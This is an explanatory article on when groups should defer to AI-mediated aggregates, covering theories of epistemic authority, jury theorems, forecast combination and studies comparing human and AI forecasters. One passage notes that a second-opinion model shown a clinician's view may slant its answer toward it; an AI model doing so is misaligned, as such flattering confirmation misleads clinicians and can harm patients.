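# When groups should defer to an AI-mediated aggregate over their own judgment

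## What it means for a group to defer to an AI-mediated aggregate

An aggregate is a single answer formed from several judgments. It can be a vote, an average, a pooled probability or a written statement of the group's view. It is AI-mediated when an AI system contributes one of the judgments, sets their weights or writes up the result. Hospitals, forecasting teams and government departments now use such aggregates. When the aggregate differs from what the people responsible would have decided, they can set it aside, count it as one piece of evidence, or defer to it, which means adopting it in place of their own judgment.

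Whether deferring is wise is partly an empirical question of whether the group or the aggregate errs more often, and on which cases. Long before AI systems existed, philosophers writing about authority also debated when it is reasonable to believe something because someone better placed believes it.

### Three jobs for the AI

A diagnostic team can use AI as an adviser, which means the doctors see its answer and then make the final decision. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared two workflows of this kind. In one, five junior specialists each worked up the patient and reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other, the AI's input arrived while the doctors were still reasoning. Accuracy rose substantially over the unassisted baseline in both.

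A forecasting team can use the same technology quite differently. Suppose three analysts must say how likely it is that a central bank will cut its interest rate by June. They write down 60%, 60% and 70%. A language model that has not seen their numbers returns 90%, and the team reports the mean, 70%. Here the AI is one judge among several, and a rule fixed beforehand does the combining, an arrangement known as independent aggregation. Nobody gets to look at the 90% and have second thoughts. (How much a mean gains over its members depends on the mathematics of pooling.)

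The ministry example comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which spent October 2025 asking the public what a national AI strategy should contain. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read the submissions and identified common themes, which human reviewers then validated and refined. The models served as the aggregator, meaning the person, rule or model that turns separate judgments into one answer, and were not asked for their own views on AI policy.

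Actual systems blur these jobs. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on decision-making with language models and sorts the models' roles into 17 recurring types, including "second opinion" and "consensus generator". In some second-opinion systems the model is shown what the clinician already thinks, and in others this is withheld. A model that has seen the clinician's view may slant its answer towards it, creating a risk of false confirmation. A hospital that buys such a system should find out whether the model sees the clinician's view before it answers.

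That detail matters because much of the value of pooling comes from independence, meaning that each judge forms a view without being swayed by the others. The junior specialists' initial diagnoses were independent of the AI, but their final ones were not. Even when judges are kept apart, people and models who learned from the same textbooks can have correlated errors, which tend to occur on the same cases and so are not canceled by pooling. If three doctors and a model all miss the same rare disease, adding the model's diagnosis to the doctors' does not help the patient.

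A group hopes for complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. A doctor working with AI must therefore outperform both an unaided doctor and the AI by itself. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output too readily, including when it is wrong. Some physicians in the diagnostic study abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect AI suggestion. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI output.

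Using an aggregator is also different from deferring to one. When the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* consultation drew 2,207 responses, an AI tool called Consult proposed a long list of themes for each question and sorted the answers under them. Officials barely deferred to it, since they added, merged and split themes, read every response, and corrected the sorting where they thought it was wrong. ISED had about five times as many respondents, and its description of the method doesn't say how many submissions the reviewers read. While reporting *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, BetaKit asked the minister's office how the AI-driven classification was weighted. A spokesperson pointed to the public summary and the published data file but did not comment on the weighting. A reader who relies on the summary alone is therefore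 deferring on the weighting, whether or not they realize it.

### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Suppose a group accepts that the aggregate is more reliable than it is. What should happen to the group's own reasons?

One school holds that people who defer to an authority should set aside their own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed this idea for political authority, asking in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify submitting one's own will to someone else's. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On her account, an authority supplies a preemptive reason, one that replaces the reasons a person already has. The person may still be aware of those reasons. For example, a driver who stops at a red light still knows that she is late, but she does not weigh her lateness against the law.

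The main support for this view is an argument from track records, which Jennifer Lackey (2018) quotes from Raz in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before attacking it. Suppose that over 100 yes-or-no questions, the aggregate gets 10 wrong, the group gets 30 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. They then disagree on 30 questions, and the aggregate is right on 25 of these and the group on 5. A group that always adopts the aggregate's answer makes 10 errors. If the group instead keeps its own answer on 12 of the 30, with no particular skill at choosing which, it will be wrong on about 10 of them. It will also make about 3 errors on the 18 where it defers, and the 5 shared errors remain. The total is about 18 errors, which is fewer than if the group never deferred but more than if it always did.

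Zagzebski describes an experiment in which a green light flashes on 75% of trials and a red light on the rest. Rats learn to always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, guessing green on about three-quarters of the trials, and are right only about 62.5% of the time.

Two of Lackey's replies concern the arithmetic. First, a group would make the same 10 errors if it treated the aggregate as evidence strong enough to outweigh its own reasons every time, so the arithmetic doesn't show that the group must exclude those reasons. Second, always following the aggregate is not the best available policy, because a group that could identify the 5 disagreements in which it was right would make only 5 errors. Lackey suggests rules such as following the authority except when one knows, or is certain, that it is wrong.

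The first reply is sound, but it doesn't change what the group should answer. The second depends on the group being able to tell when the aggregate is wrong, a skill it may not have. Overriding the aggregate when the group *knows* it is wrong improves the record by definition, but overriding it when the group feels certain helps only if that certainty is a reliable sign of error. The group can check this by counting how often its past overrides were right.

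Lackey also worries about absurd answers. In Zagzebski's own example, a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. A patient recognizes this as crazy by using background knowledge, which the authority was supposed to have replaced. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends replacement and accepts most of this consequence. It argues that replaced reasons stay in the mind and can make a true statement feel obviously false, as when a logic instructor correctly tells a beginner that an argument he finds plainly invalid is valid. For Grundmann, that feeling alone doesn't justify rejecting the expert's answer. The grounds have to come from outside the expert's domain. In a hospital, a log showing that the system had received another patient's scan could be a ground for discarding its output, because the log doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about radiology.

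This is hard to accept fully for AI systems, which can fail without leaving such a log. But a weaker version of Grundmann's point still holds. Thinking "that can't be right" is a reason to check an AI system's output, but a poor reason to overrule it.

### When the group knows something the aggregate does not

Raz's argument assumes that no other relevant information is available. Groups often have other information, and in those cases the rival views differ less than their labels suggest.

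Grundmann argues for replacement on the grounds that an expert has normally already considered the layperson's evidence. Someone who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice, or weighs it worse than the expert did. The argument does not apply when there is reason to think the layperson has evidence the expert lacks, and Grundmann explicitly says that such evidence is not replaced. Lackey would weigh this evidence along with everything else.

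In the central bank example, one analyst learned this morning that the governor has resigned, and the model's information ends last week. Both views allow her to move away from the model's 90% because of this news. They differ on her other knowledge, such as her general sense of how cautious central bankers are, which the model has presumably already picked up from a great deal of text. That sense no longer counts on the replacement view, while on the weighing view it counts for whatever it is worth, and she has to guess how much of it the model's figure already reflects.

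A group deciding whether to defer needs to know what went into the aggregate. In the forecasting team, the reported 70% already includes the analysts' own views, so an analyst who shades it back toward her original 60% counts her own view twice. A doctor whose diagnosis never entered the AI's calculation can add it without double counting.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the dispute to AI directly and thinks the dangers of replacement get worse there. An AI system's reasoning is opaque and its record may be excellent, so users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account when it has not. Lange's alternative is a default of deference that a user withholds or revisits in four situations:

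- the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated;
- evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user holds independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. Lange presents this as a weighing view, though that last step accepts much of Raz's position. Lange thinks few current systems will easily meet the standard for being an authority, but narrowly focused medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

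The exception for unconsidered reasons is broad. Nearly any clinician who has met the patient can claim to know something the system does not, and a group that accepts every such claim has stopped deferring. Lange mentions the remedy of giving the system the missing information and asking again. This also imposes some discipline, because somebody has to write the information down. If the answer does not change, that suggests either that the information mattered little or that the system handles it badly.

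None of these philosophers was writing mainly about groups, which add a complication. Grundmann defines expertise as relative to someone, so the same aggregate may be an expert relative to a junior doctor but not relative to the consultant. A team's relevant comparison is between the aggregate and the answer the team would have reached by its usual procedure, which is much harder to outperform than the average member.

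### What accuracy can mean

All of this assumes that someone can tell who was right. A group can keep score on questions whose answers become known, such as whether the central bank cut its rate by June, or the many diagnoses that a biopsy can settle. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. If the team gave 70% to a rate cut that happened and 20% to a resignation that did not, the squared differences are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.2² = 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

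Other questions have factual answers that come too late to inform the decision, or never come. A ministry planning for the labor market of 2045 must act decades before anyone can check its forecast. Some medical questions never resolve because the patient received the treatment and nobody will learn what would have happened without it. In such cases the group can only look at the aggregate's record on questions that did resolve, and argue that those resemble the one at hand. A good record on six-month forecasts is some evidence about twenty-year ones, but the group has to judge how much without relying on the aggregate.

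The difficulty is greater for questions of value. Lackey cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that experts are easiest to identify where an independent check shows who is right, and that moral questions offer no such check. The track-record argument therefore has no record to rely on. Lackey borrows Alvin Goldman's distinction between the primary questions of a field and secondary questions about the arguments and opinions that bear on them. Counting submissions cannot answer the primary question of how strictly Canada ought to regulate AI, but an aggregate can still be right or wrong about secondary questions, such as what people argued, how many of them argued it, and where they split. For questions of value, accuracy has to mean fidelity to the group's arguments and opinions, and the same goes for a statement that an AI writes on a group's behalf.

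An aggregate can lose fidelity to its inputs without readers noticing. ISED put 32 reports from its expert task force through the same process as the public responses, and Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary with the reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put domestic firms at a disadvantage. The summary omitted most of that dispute and presented trust as an objective everyone shared. Geist's comparison also relied on AI summaries, from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and it cannot show whether ISED's models or its officials removed the disagreement. The comparison was possible only because the government had published the experts' reports in full.

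### Deferring on a fact and keeping the decision

A group can adopt an aggregate as its belief without agreeing to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments (such as a doctor's diagnosis) are reasons for belief, from practical authorities, whose directives (such as a speed limit) are reasons for action. A cancer team can adopt a pooled estimate of a 30% chance of recurrence and still let the patient decide whether that risk justifies chemotherapy. ISED's report likewise treats the submissions as informing a strategy that the government had yet to write.

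Preemptive reasons can also be limited in scope. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction overrides an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous. A team can likewise agree in advance that the aggregate settles only the probability.

Whoever keeps the decision, though, needs to know the grounds for the number as well as the number itself. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on the word of a trusted colleague, without having seen the tests. What she says is true, and she may even know it, but she can't answer the patient's questions about the diagnosis. A team that adopts an aggregate without knowing its grounds is equally unable to explain it.

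The division also fails when the system returns only a recommendation. A recommendation to treat depends on the estimated probability of disease and on a threshold, and whoever set the threshold has already judged how much worse it is to miss a case than to treat someone needlessly. A group that receives only the recommendation cannot defer on the probability while making that value judgment itself, so it should ask for the probability.

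## When combining judgments beats the group, the AI, or both

A pooled answer can be right more often than any of the judgments that went into it. The gain depends as much on whether the judges make the same mistakes as on how accurate they are. The mathematics is simplest for a yes-or-no vote.

### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published the founding result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If all members of a group have the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

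If nine doctors each judge whether a scan shows a tumor, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five doctors are. The chance that exactly k of the nine are right is C(9,k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k doctors out of nine. Summing this from k = 5 to k = 9 gives 0.90. With three such doctors, the majority would be right 78% of the time.

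That 90% is an average over close votes and lopsided ones. When judges are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters, so a 5–4 majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single doctor. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyzes the same effect for panels of AI models. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6.

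Disagreement among advisers doesn't by itself show that pooling their judgments has failed. If 20 independent advisers are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time.

### What shared mistakes do

Even doctors who never confer can make correlated errors, because their votes have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls common causes. For example, a misleading scan will mislead most of the people who read it.

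Suppose that 80% of scans are ordinary and each doctor reads these correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% are deceptive, and each doctor reads these correctly only 30% of the time. Each doctor is still right on 70% of scans overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). But the majority of nine is now right on 98% of the ordinary scans and 10% of the deceptive ones, or 80% overall rather than 90%. Adding doctors won't help, because even an enormous panel, which would get every ordinary scan right and every deceptive one wrong, would score 80%. In the encyclopedia's general version of this result, a group's accuracy approaches, as the group grows, the share of cases in which the common evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way.

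Even a weak correlation can do this damage. In this example, the correlation between any two doctors' being right is only about 0.19. The amount of damage can also vary at the same correlation. If all nine doctors instead copied one senior colleague, who is also right 70% of the time, on 19% of scans and judged independently on the rest, the correlation between any two doctors would be the same, but the majority would be right 86% of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes the general point that patterns of dependence with identical pairwise correlations can produce very different majority accuracies. A group that wants to know what pooling will gain should therefore also count how often most of its members are wrong together.

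Shared errors also make unanimity less reassuring. If the nine doctors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in 2,000 times. In the example with deceptive scans, it is wrong about 7 times in 100. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent judges would. If the panel splits less often, and neither easy questions nor unequal skill explains the difference, its members probably share errors. This check is also useful for panels of AI models, which may have learned from much the same data.

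### How much weight the AI's vote deserves

Equal votes waste information when one judge is much better than the others. To find the best weights, suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that each judge's accuracy is the same whichever answer is true. A judge with accuracy p is then p/(1−p) times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. If the judges are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The group should therefore add log(p/(1−p)) for each "yes", subtract it for each "no", and answer "yes" if the total is positive.

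In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich credit this log-odds rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. The rule gives no weight to a judge who is right half the time.

Now let an AI with accuracy a disagree with two members who agree with each other and each have accuracy h. The AI should prevail only if

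a/(1−a) > (h/(1−h))²

For h = 0.75, each member's odds of being right are 3 to 1, and together they make 9 to 1. The AI must therefore be more than 90% accurate to overrule them. Against three such members it would need to exceed 96%. If the two members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, however, the second opinion partly repeats the first, and the threshold falls from 90% to about 84%. (This assumes that the AI's own errors remain independent of theirs.)

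The rule can produce complementarity even when the group and the AI are equally accurate. Suppose the nine doctors have an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same as their majority. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1, which outweighs a margin of one vote (2.3 to 1) but not a margin of three (12.7 to 1). So the AI should settle the 5–4 votes, about a quarter of all scans, and the doctors should settle the rest. Together they are right 95% of the time, compared with 90% if they always defer to the AI or always ignore it.

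Combining the judgments of one person and one AI cannot beat the better of the two if each gives only a "yes" or a "no". When they agree, there is nothing to decide, and when they disagree, the combining rule always follows the more accurate one. To do better, they need something more, such as a confidence rating from each or a second person to break ties, as in the hybrid confirmation tree of Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026).

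If one answer is more common than the other, the count should start from the prior odds instead of zero. If one scan in ten shows a tumor, the prior odds of a tumor are 1 to 9, and a "tumor" verdict from a 90% accurate AI raises them only to even. Berend and Kontorovich regard this as a minor complication because a group can easily estimate how common each answer is. They call independence the truly restrictive assumption.

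In practice a group also has to estimate each judge's accuracy from a record that may be short. An AI that got 20 out of 20 test cases right would receive infinite weight under the log-odds formula. Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is best for every set of true accuracies, and for short records they analyze a gentler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With this weight, an AI that scored 95% gets 0.45 and two agreeing members who scored 75% get 0.25 each, so the AI cannot overrule them, as it could under the log-odds rule. The gentler rule limits the influence of lucky streaks, but it cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding judge.

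### Averaging numerical estimates

Estimates of a quantity, such as next year's unemployment rate or the number of beds a hospital will need, are easier to improve by combining than votes are, because one judge's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. Even with only two judges, the combined estimate can therefore be more accurate than either judge's own.

The economists Bates and Granger derived the best weights in 1969. Suppose the AI's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of σₐ and the group's have a spread of σ_g, that neither tends to err in one direction, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the group gets weight w and the AI gets 1−w, the squared spread of the combined error is

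w²σ_g² + (1−w)²σₐ² + 2w(1−w)ρσₐσ_g

This is smallest when

w = (σₐ² − ρσₐσ_g) / (σₐ² + σ_g² − 2ρσₐσ_g)

With error spreads of 10 for the AI and 14 for the group and a correlation of 0.3, the numerator is 100 − 42 = 58 and the denominator is 100 + 196 − 84 = 212. The group should therefore get about 27% of the weight, even though it is clearly the worse forecaster. The next table shows how the combined error changes as the correlation rises. The AI alone has an error spread of 10.

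| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the group | Error spread with best weight | Error spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |

The group's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, here 10/14 or about 0.71. Above that point the formula gives the group a negative weight, because the group then makes much the same errors as the AI, only larger, so the gap between the two forecasts suggests which way the AI is wrong. Few groups would trust an estimate of the correlation enough to use a negative weight, so for most purposes it means leaving the group's number out. With these spreads, a plain average beats the AI alone only if the correlation is below about 0.37.

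Still, plain averages have a surprisingly good record. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes many comparisons in which they matched or beat more refined methods. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues argue in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens because the formula's weights are best only if the spreads and the correlation are known, and estimating them adds error. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the weighted combination does worse than a plain average if the estimated weight is typically off by more than about 23 percentage points.

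That margin is generous for two judges. If their errors follow the same pattern across questions, about ten resolved questions are enough to get within it. But with ten forecasters there are 45 correlations to estimate, and if one of the judges is a model that its developer updates every few months, its error spread may not stay the same for long.

As a compromise, Bates and Granger suggested weighting each forecaster by the inverse of its average squared error and ignoring the correlations. The review reports that this has worked better than estimating the correlations. In the example, it raises the group's weight from 27% to 34% and the combined error spread only from 9.17 to 9.22. At a correlation of 0.71, though, the same weights give an error spread of 10.5, which is worse than using the AI alone, so averaging can do harm when the group's forecasts closely track the AI's.

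### Fewer errors can cost more

Everything so far treats errors of the same size as equally bad, but they seldom are. Consider 1,000 screening cases. The group misses 20 patients who have the disease and raises 90 false alarms. The aggregate misses 30 patients and raises 40 false alarms.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss equals 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 |
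| Aggregate | 30 | 40 | 70 | 340 |

The aggregate is more accurate, with 70 errors against 110, but it produces 10 more misses and 50 fewer false alarms. The two are therefore equally good when a miss does as much harm as five false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as ten, the aggregate is the worse choice. A group only has to decide whether a miss does more or less than five times the harm of a false alarm.

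The group should also check whether it can change the aggregate's threshold. An aggregate that flags patients at a 20% probability of disease might catch the cases it missed if the threshold were 10%, and still raise fewer false alarms than the group does. This is another reason to ask for probabilities rather than verdicts.

Numerical estimates raise the same issue. Bates and Granger's formula treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, but a hospital that runs short of beds is in more trouble than one with a few to spare. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights can change considerably when errors in one direction are worse.

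### What happened when people worked with AI

These calculations show what a fixed rule could achieve. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out what people actually achieve with an AI. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To put very different tasks on one scale, the researchers expressed the 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

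On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average conceals a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination fell well short of it (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

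| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Averaging the two abilities can't explain the 90% accuracy, since the average of 73% and 81% is lower than that. The suggestion fits the data, but the experiments did not test it directly. Some of the split may also be arithmetic, because the further ahead the AI is, the more accuracy a person can lose by overriding it.

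More than 95% of the systems studied used AI as an adviser, so the −0.23 result is not evidence against combining independent judgments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) write in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical rule has well-documented gains over either alone. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but three are too few to rule out chance.

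The type of task also mattered. About 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and for these the estimated effect of combining people and AI was negative (g = −0.27). For open-ended work such as writing, it was positive (g = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the study, lists diagnosis and demand forecasting among the decisions on which people with AI often did worse than AI alone. These are close to the decisions that clinicians and forecasting teams face.

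The −0.23 may not hold for a particular hospital, because results varied widely between experiments, far more than chance would produce. Many participants were crowdworkers, and some experiments judged accuracy on as few as 15 images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and their co-authors reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the combination did slightly better than the better of the people or the AI alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but both estimates are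 very uncertain. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Even so, a team that regularly learns how its cases turned out has an advantage that most of these participants lacked.

Nearly all of this research predates the wide use of generative AI. The same three researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find and read the papers. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier sample. As in that sample, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52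 to −0.18).

The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most studies did not measure the AI's performance alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many experiments probably used models weaker than today's. A stronger AI would make it harder for a person to add anything, so newer models may well widen the gap. Dividing the work between people and AI was again associated with better results, although this comparison was exploratory.

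### Overriding the aggregate on private information

If an aggregate is more accurate than the group, the best argument for overriding it is that the group has information the aggregate doesn't include. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave the classic example in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should disregard the formula.

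The log-odds rule shows why a broken leg justifies overriding the prediction and most private information doesn't. A 90% prediction that the professor will go to the movies means odds of 9 to 1. To reverse it, a fact must be more than nine times as likely on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes out. A freshly broken leg easily meets that threshold. Suppose instead that a colleague noticed he looked tired at lunch, and that this is twice as common on days when he stays home in the evening. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so the colleague should lower the estimate but still bet on the movies.

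On yes-or-no questions, overriding an AI therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 such questions with 90% accuracy, making 100 errors, and the group overrides it 100 times. Even if the group is three times as good as chance at finding the AI's errors, it fixes only 30 and creates 70 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 140.

That threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, a doctor who overrides the AI's all-clear to order another test needs to be right only slightly more than 1 time in 11. To send home a patient the AI has flagged, she needs to be right more than 10 times in 11. A hospital could reasonably let a doctor order the extra test on her own judgment but require a second opinion before she sends a flagged patient home.

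The experiments suggest that people override the AI too readily when it is better than they are. In the hotel-review task, people who could see the AI's answers scored 69%, but would have scored 73% if they had copied them all. Each review was either fake or genuine, so most of their departures from the AI's answers must have been mistakes. The average loss of 0.54 across all the cases in which the AI was better also suggests this, although an average doesn't show how often people departed from the AI's answers, or why.

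The people judging hotel reviews read the same text as the AI, so they had little private information to contribute. The results are a reason not to override an AI on a general impression of the same material, but they provide little evidence about overrides based on a fact the AI never received, such as when a doctor has watched a patient struggle to cross the room and the model has seen only the scan. A group can learn how often its fact-based overrides are right by tallying them separately from those for which nobody could name a fact.

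## Testing the aggregate against the group's record in forecasting

A group has to track its own results and an AI's to find out how accurate each is. Forecasting is a good example because forecasters state probabilities, outcomes are often known within months, and several organizations publicly compare people with AI systems.

A group that wants to run its own test should do the following:

1. Choose questions like the ones it has to decide, and have both the group and the AI answer all of them.
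2. Record both forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and before either side sees the other's, using information from the same date.
3. Compare the AI with the best forecast the group could otherwise get, usually its own median or a market price.
4. Decide in advance how many questions to use, and how much worse than the group the AI can be before deferring stops being worthwhile.
5. Score the average of the two forecasts as well, to see whether the AI adds anything to what the group already knew.

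The scores mean little if the forecast itself changes the outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose a team of analysts and an AI each forecast the same five events.

| Event | Group | AI | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank cuts its rate by June | 60% | 90% | 75% | 1 |
| Finance minister resigns | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| Parliament passes the budget on time | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1 |
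| Inflation exceeds 4% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Largest union calls a strike | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| **Brier score** | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.121 | |

The AI forecast better than the group, and the average of their forecasts did slightly better than the AI. On every question, though, either the AI or the group was closer to the outcome than the average was.

A short formula gives the size of the gain:

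Brier score of the average = mean of the two Brier scores − D/4

Here D is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. In the example D is 0.098, so the average scores 0.145 − 0.0245, or about 0.121. A plain average beats the better forecaster only if D is more than twice the gap between the two forecasters' scores. The gap is 0.038, so D had to exceed 0.076. When D is between one and two times the gap, the weaker forecaster should still get some weight, but less than half. When D is smaller than the gap, the better forecaster should get all the weight.

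A group can calculate D before any questions resolve. If its forecasts and the AI's typically differ by 10 percentage points, D is 0.01, and a plain average can't beat the better of the two by more than 0.0025, which is too small a gain for most teams to go to any trouble for.

Five questions are far too few to show which forecasts are more accurate. If parliament had missed its deadline, the AI would have scored 0.086 and the average 0.161, and the team would have concluded that it should adopt the AI's forecasts.

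### A test on the same questions

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that come close to this procedure. In spring 2026, 173 AI forecasting bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus picked for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

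Time limits like this can also stop people from adjusting a model's forecasts. On ForecastBench, another public comparison, people had seven days, while the teams running language models got the questions 24 hours before the deadline. Berger and colleagues explain that this was too little time to steer the forecasts by hand.

Metaculus chose its team of ten bots by their scores on tournament questions other than the 99 used to test the team. With 173 bots, some will do well on any 99 questions by luck, and choosing the team on the same 99 would have inflated its score. A ministry comparing several vendors faces the same problem, so it should choose a vendor on one set of questions and test that choice on another.

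On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score for an event that happens is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability for the event and p is the Pros'. If the bots' forecast is 80% and the Pros' is 90%, the bots score −11.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it doesn't.

The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, that would mean the bots typically put about 1% less probability on what happened than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored −20.03 over 93 questions (interval −28.63 to −11.41), or about 18% less by the same conversion. The title of the official write-up, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), is fair. The Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots stayed close because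 many of their wins were larger.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two teams are equal. At the lower end of this one, the bots would assign about 5% less probability to the correct outcome than the Pros. Some groups would accept that gap for a forecast that costs little and arrives in an hour, and others wouldn't, so a group should decide before seeing the results how large a gap it will accept.

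More questions would narrow the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. It would take about 830 questions of this kind to distinguish a gap of 1.25 from zero, whereas a gap of 20 points was clear with 93. So a group that resolves a few dozen questions a year can learn fairly quickly that an aggregate is bad, but it may need many years to show that a good one matches its own forecasts.

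The next tournament narrowed the gap a little further. In summer 2026 the bot team scored −0.26, as Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Individual bots also moved up. In spring, nine of the ten Pros had beaten every individual bot, and in summer only four did. (Rankings of individuals depend more on luck than comparisons of teams do.)

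Bots have done well in open competition too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

Pooling bots helped only up to a point. In spring, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding bots beyond ten made the aggregate worse. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A median weights every bot equally, so many weak bots can outweigh the ten best. A vendor's claim that its forecast combines hundreds of models is therefore no reason to choose it, unless the vendor has left out the weak ones.

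### A test on different questions

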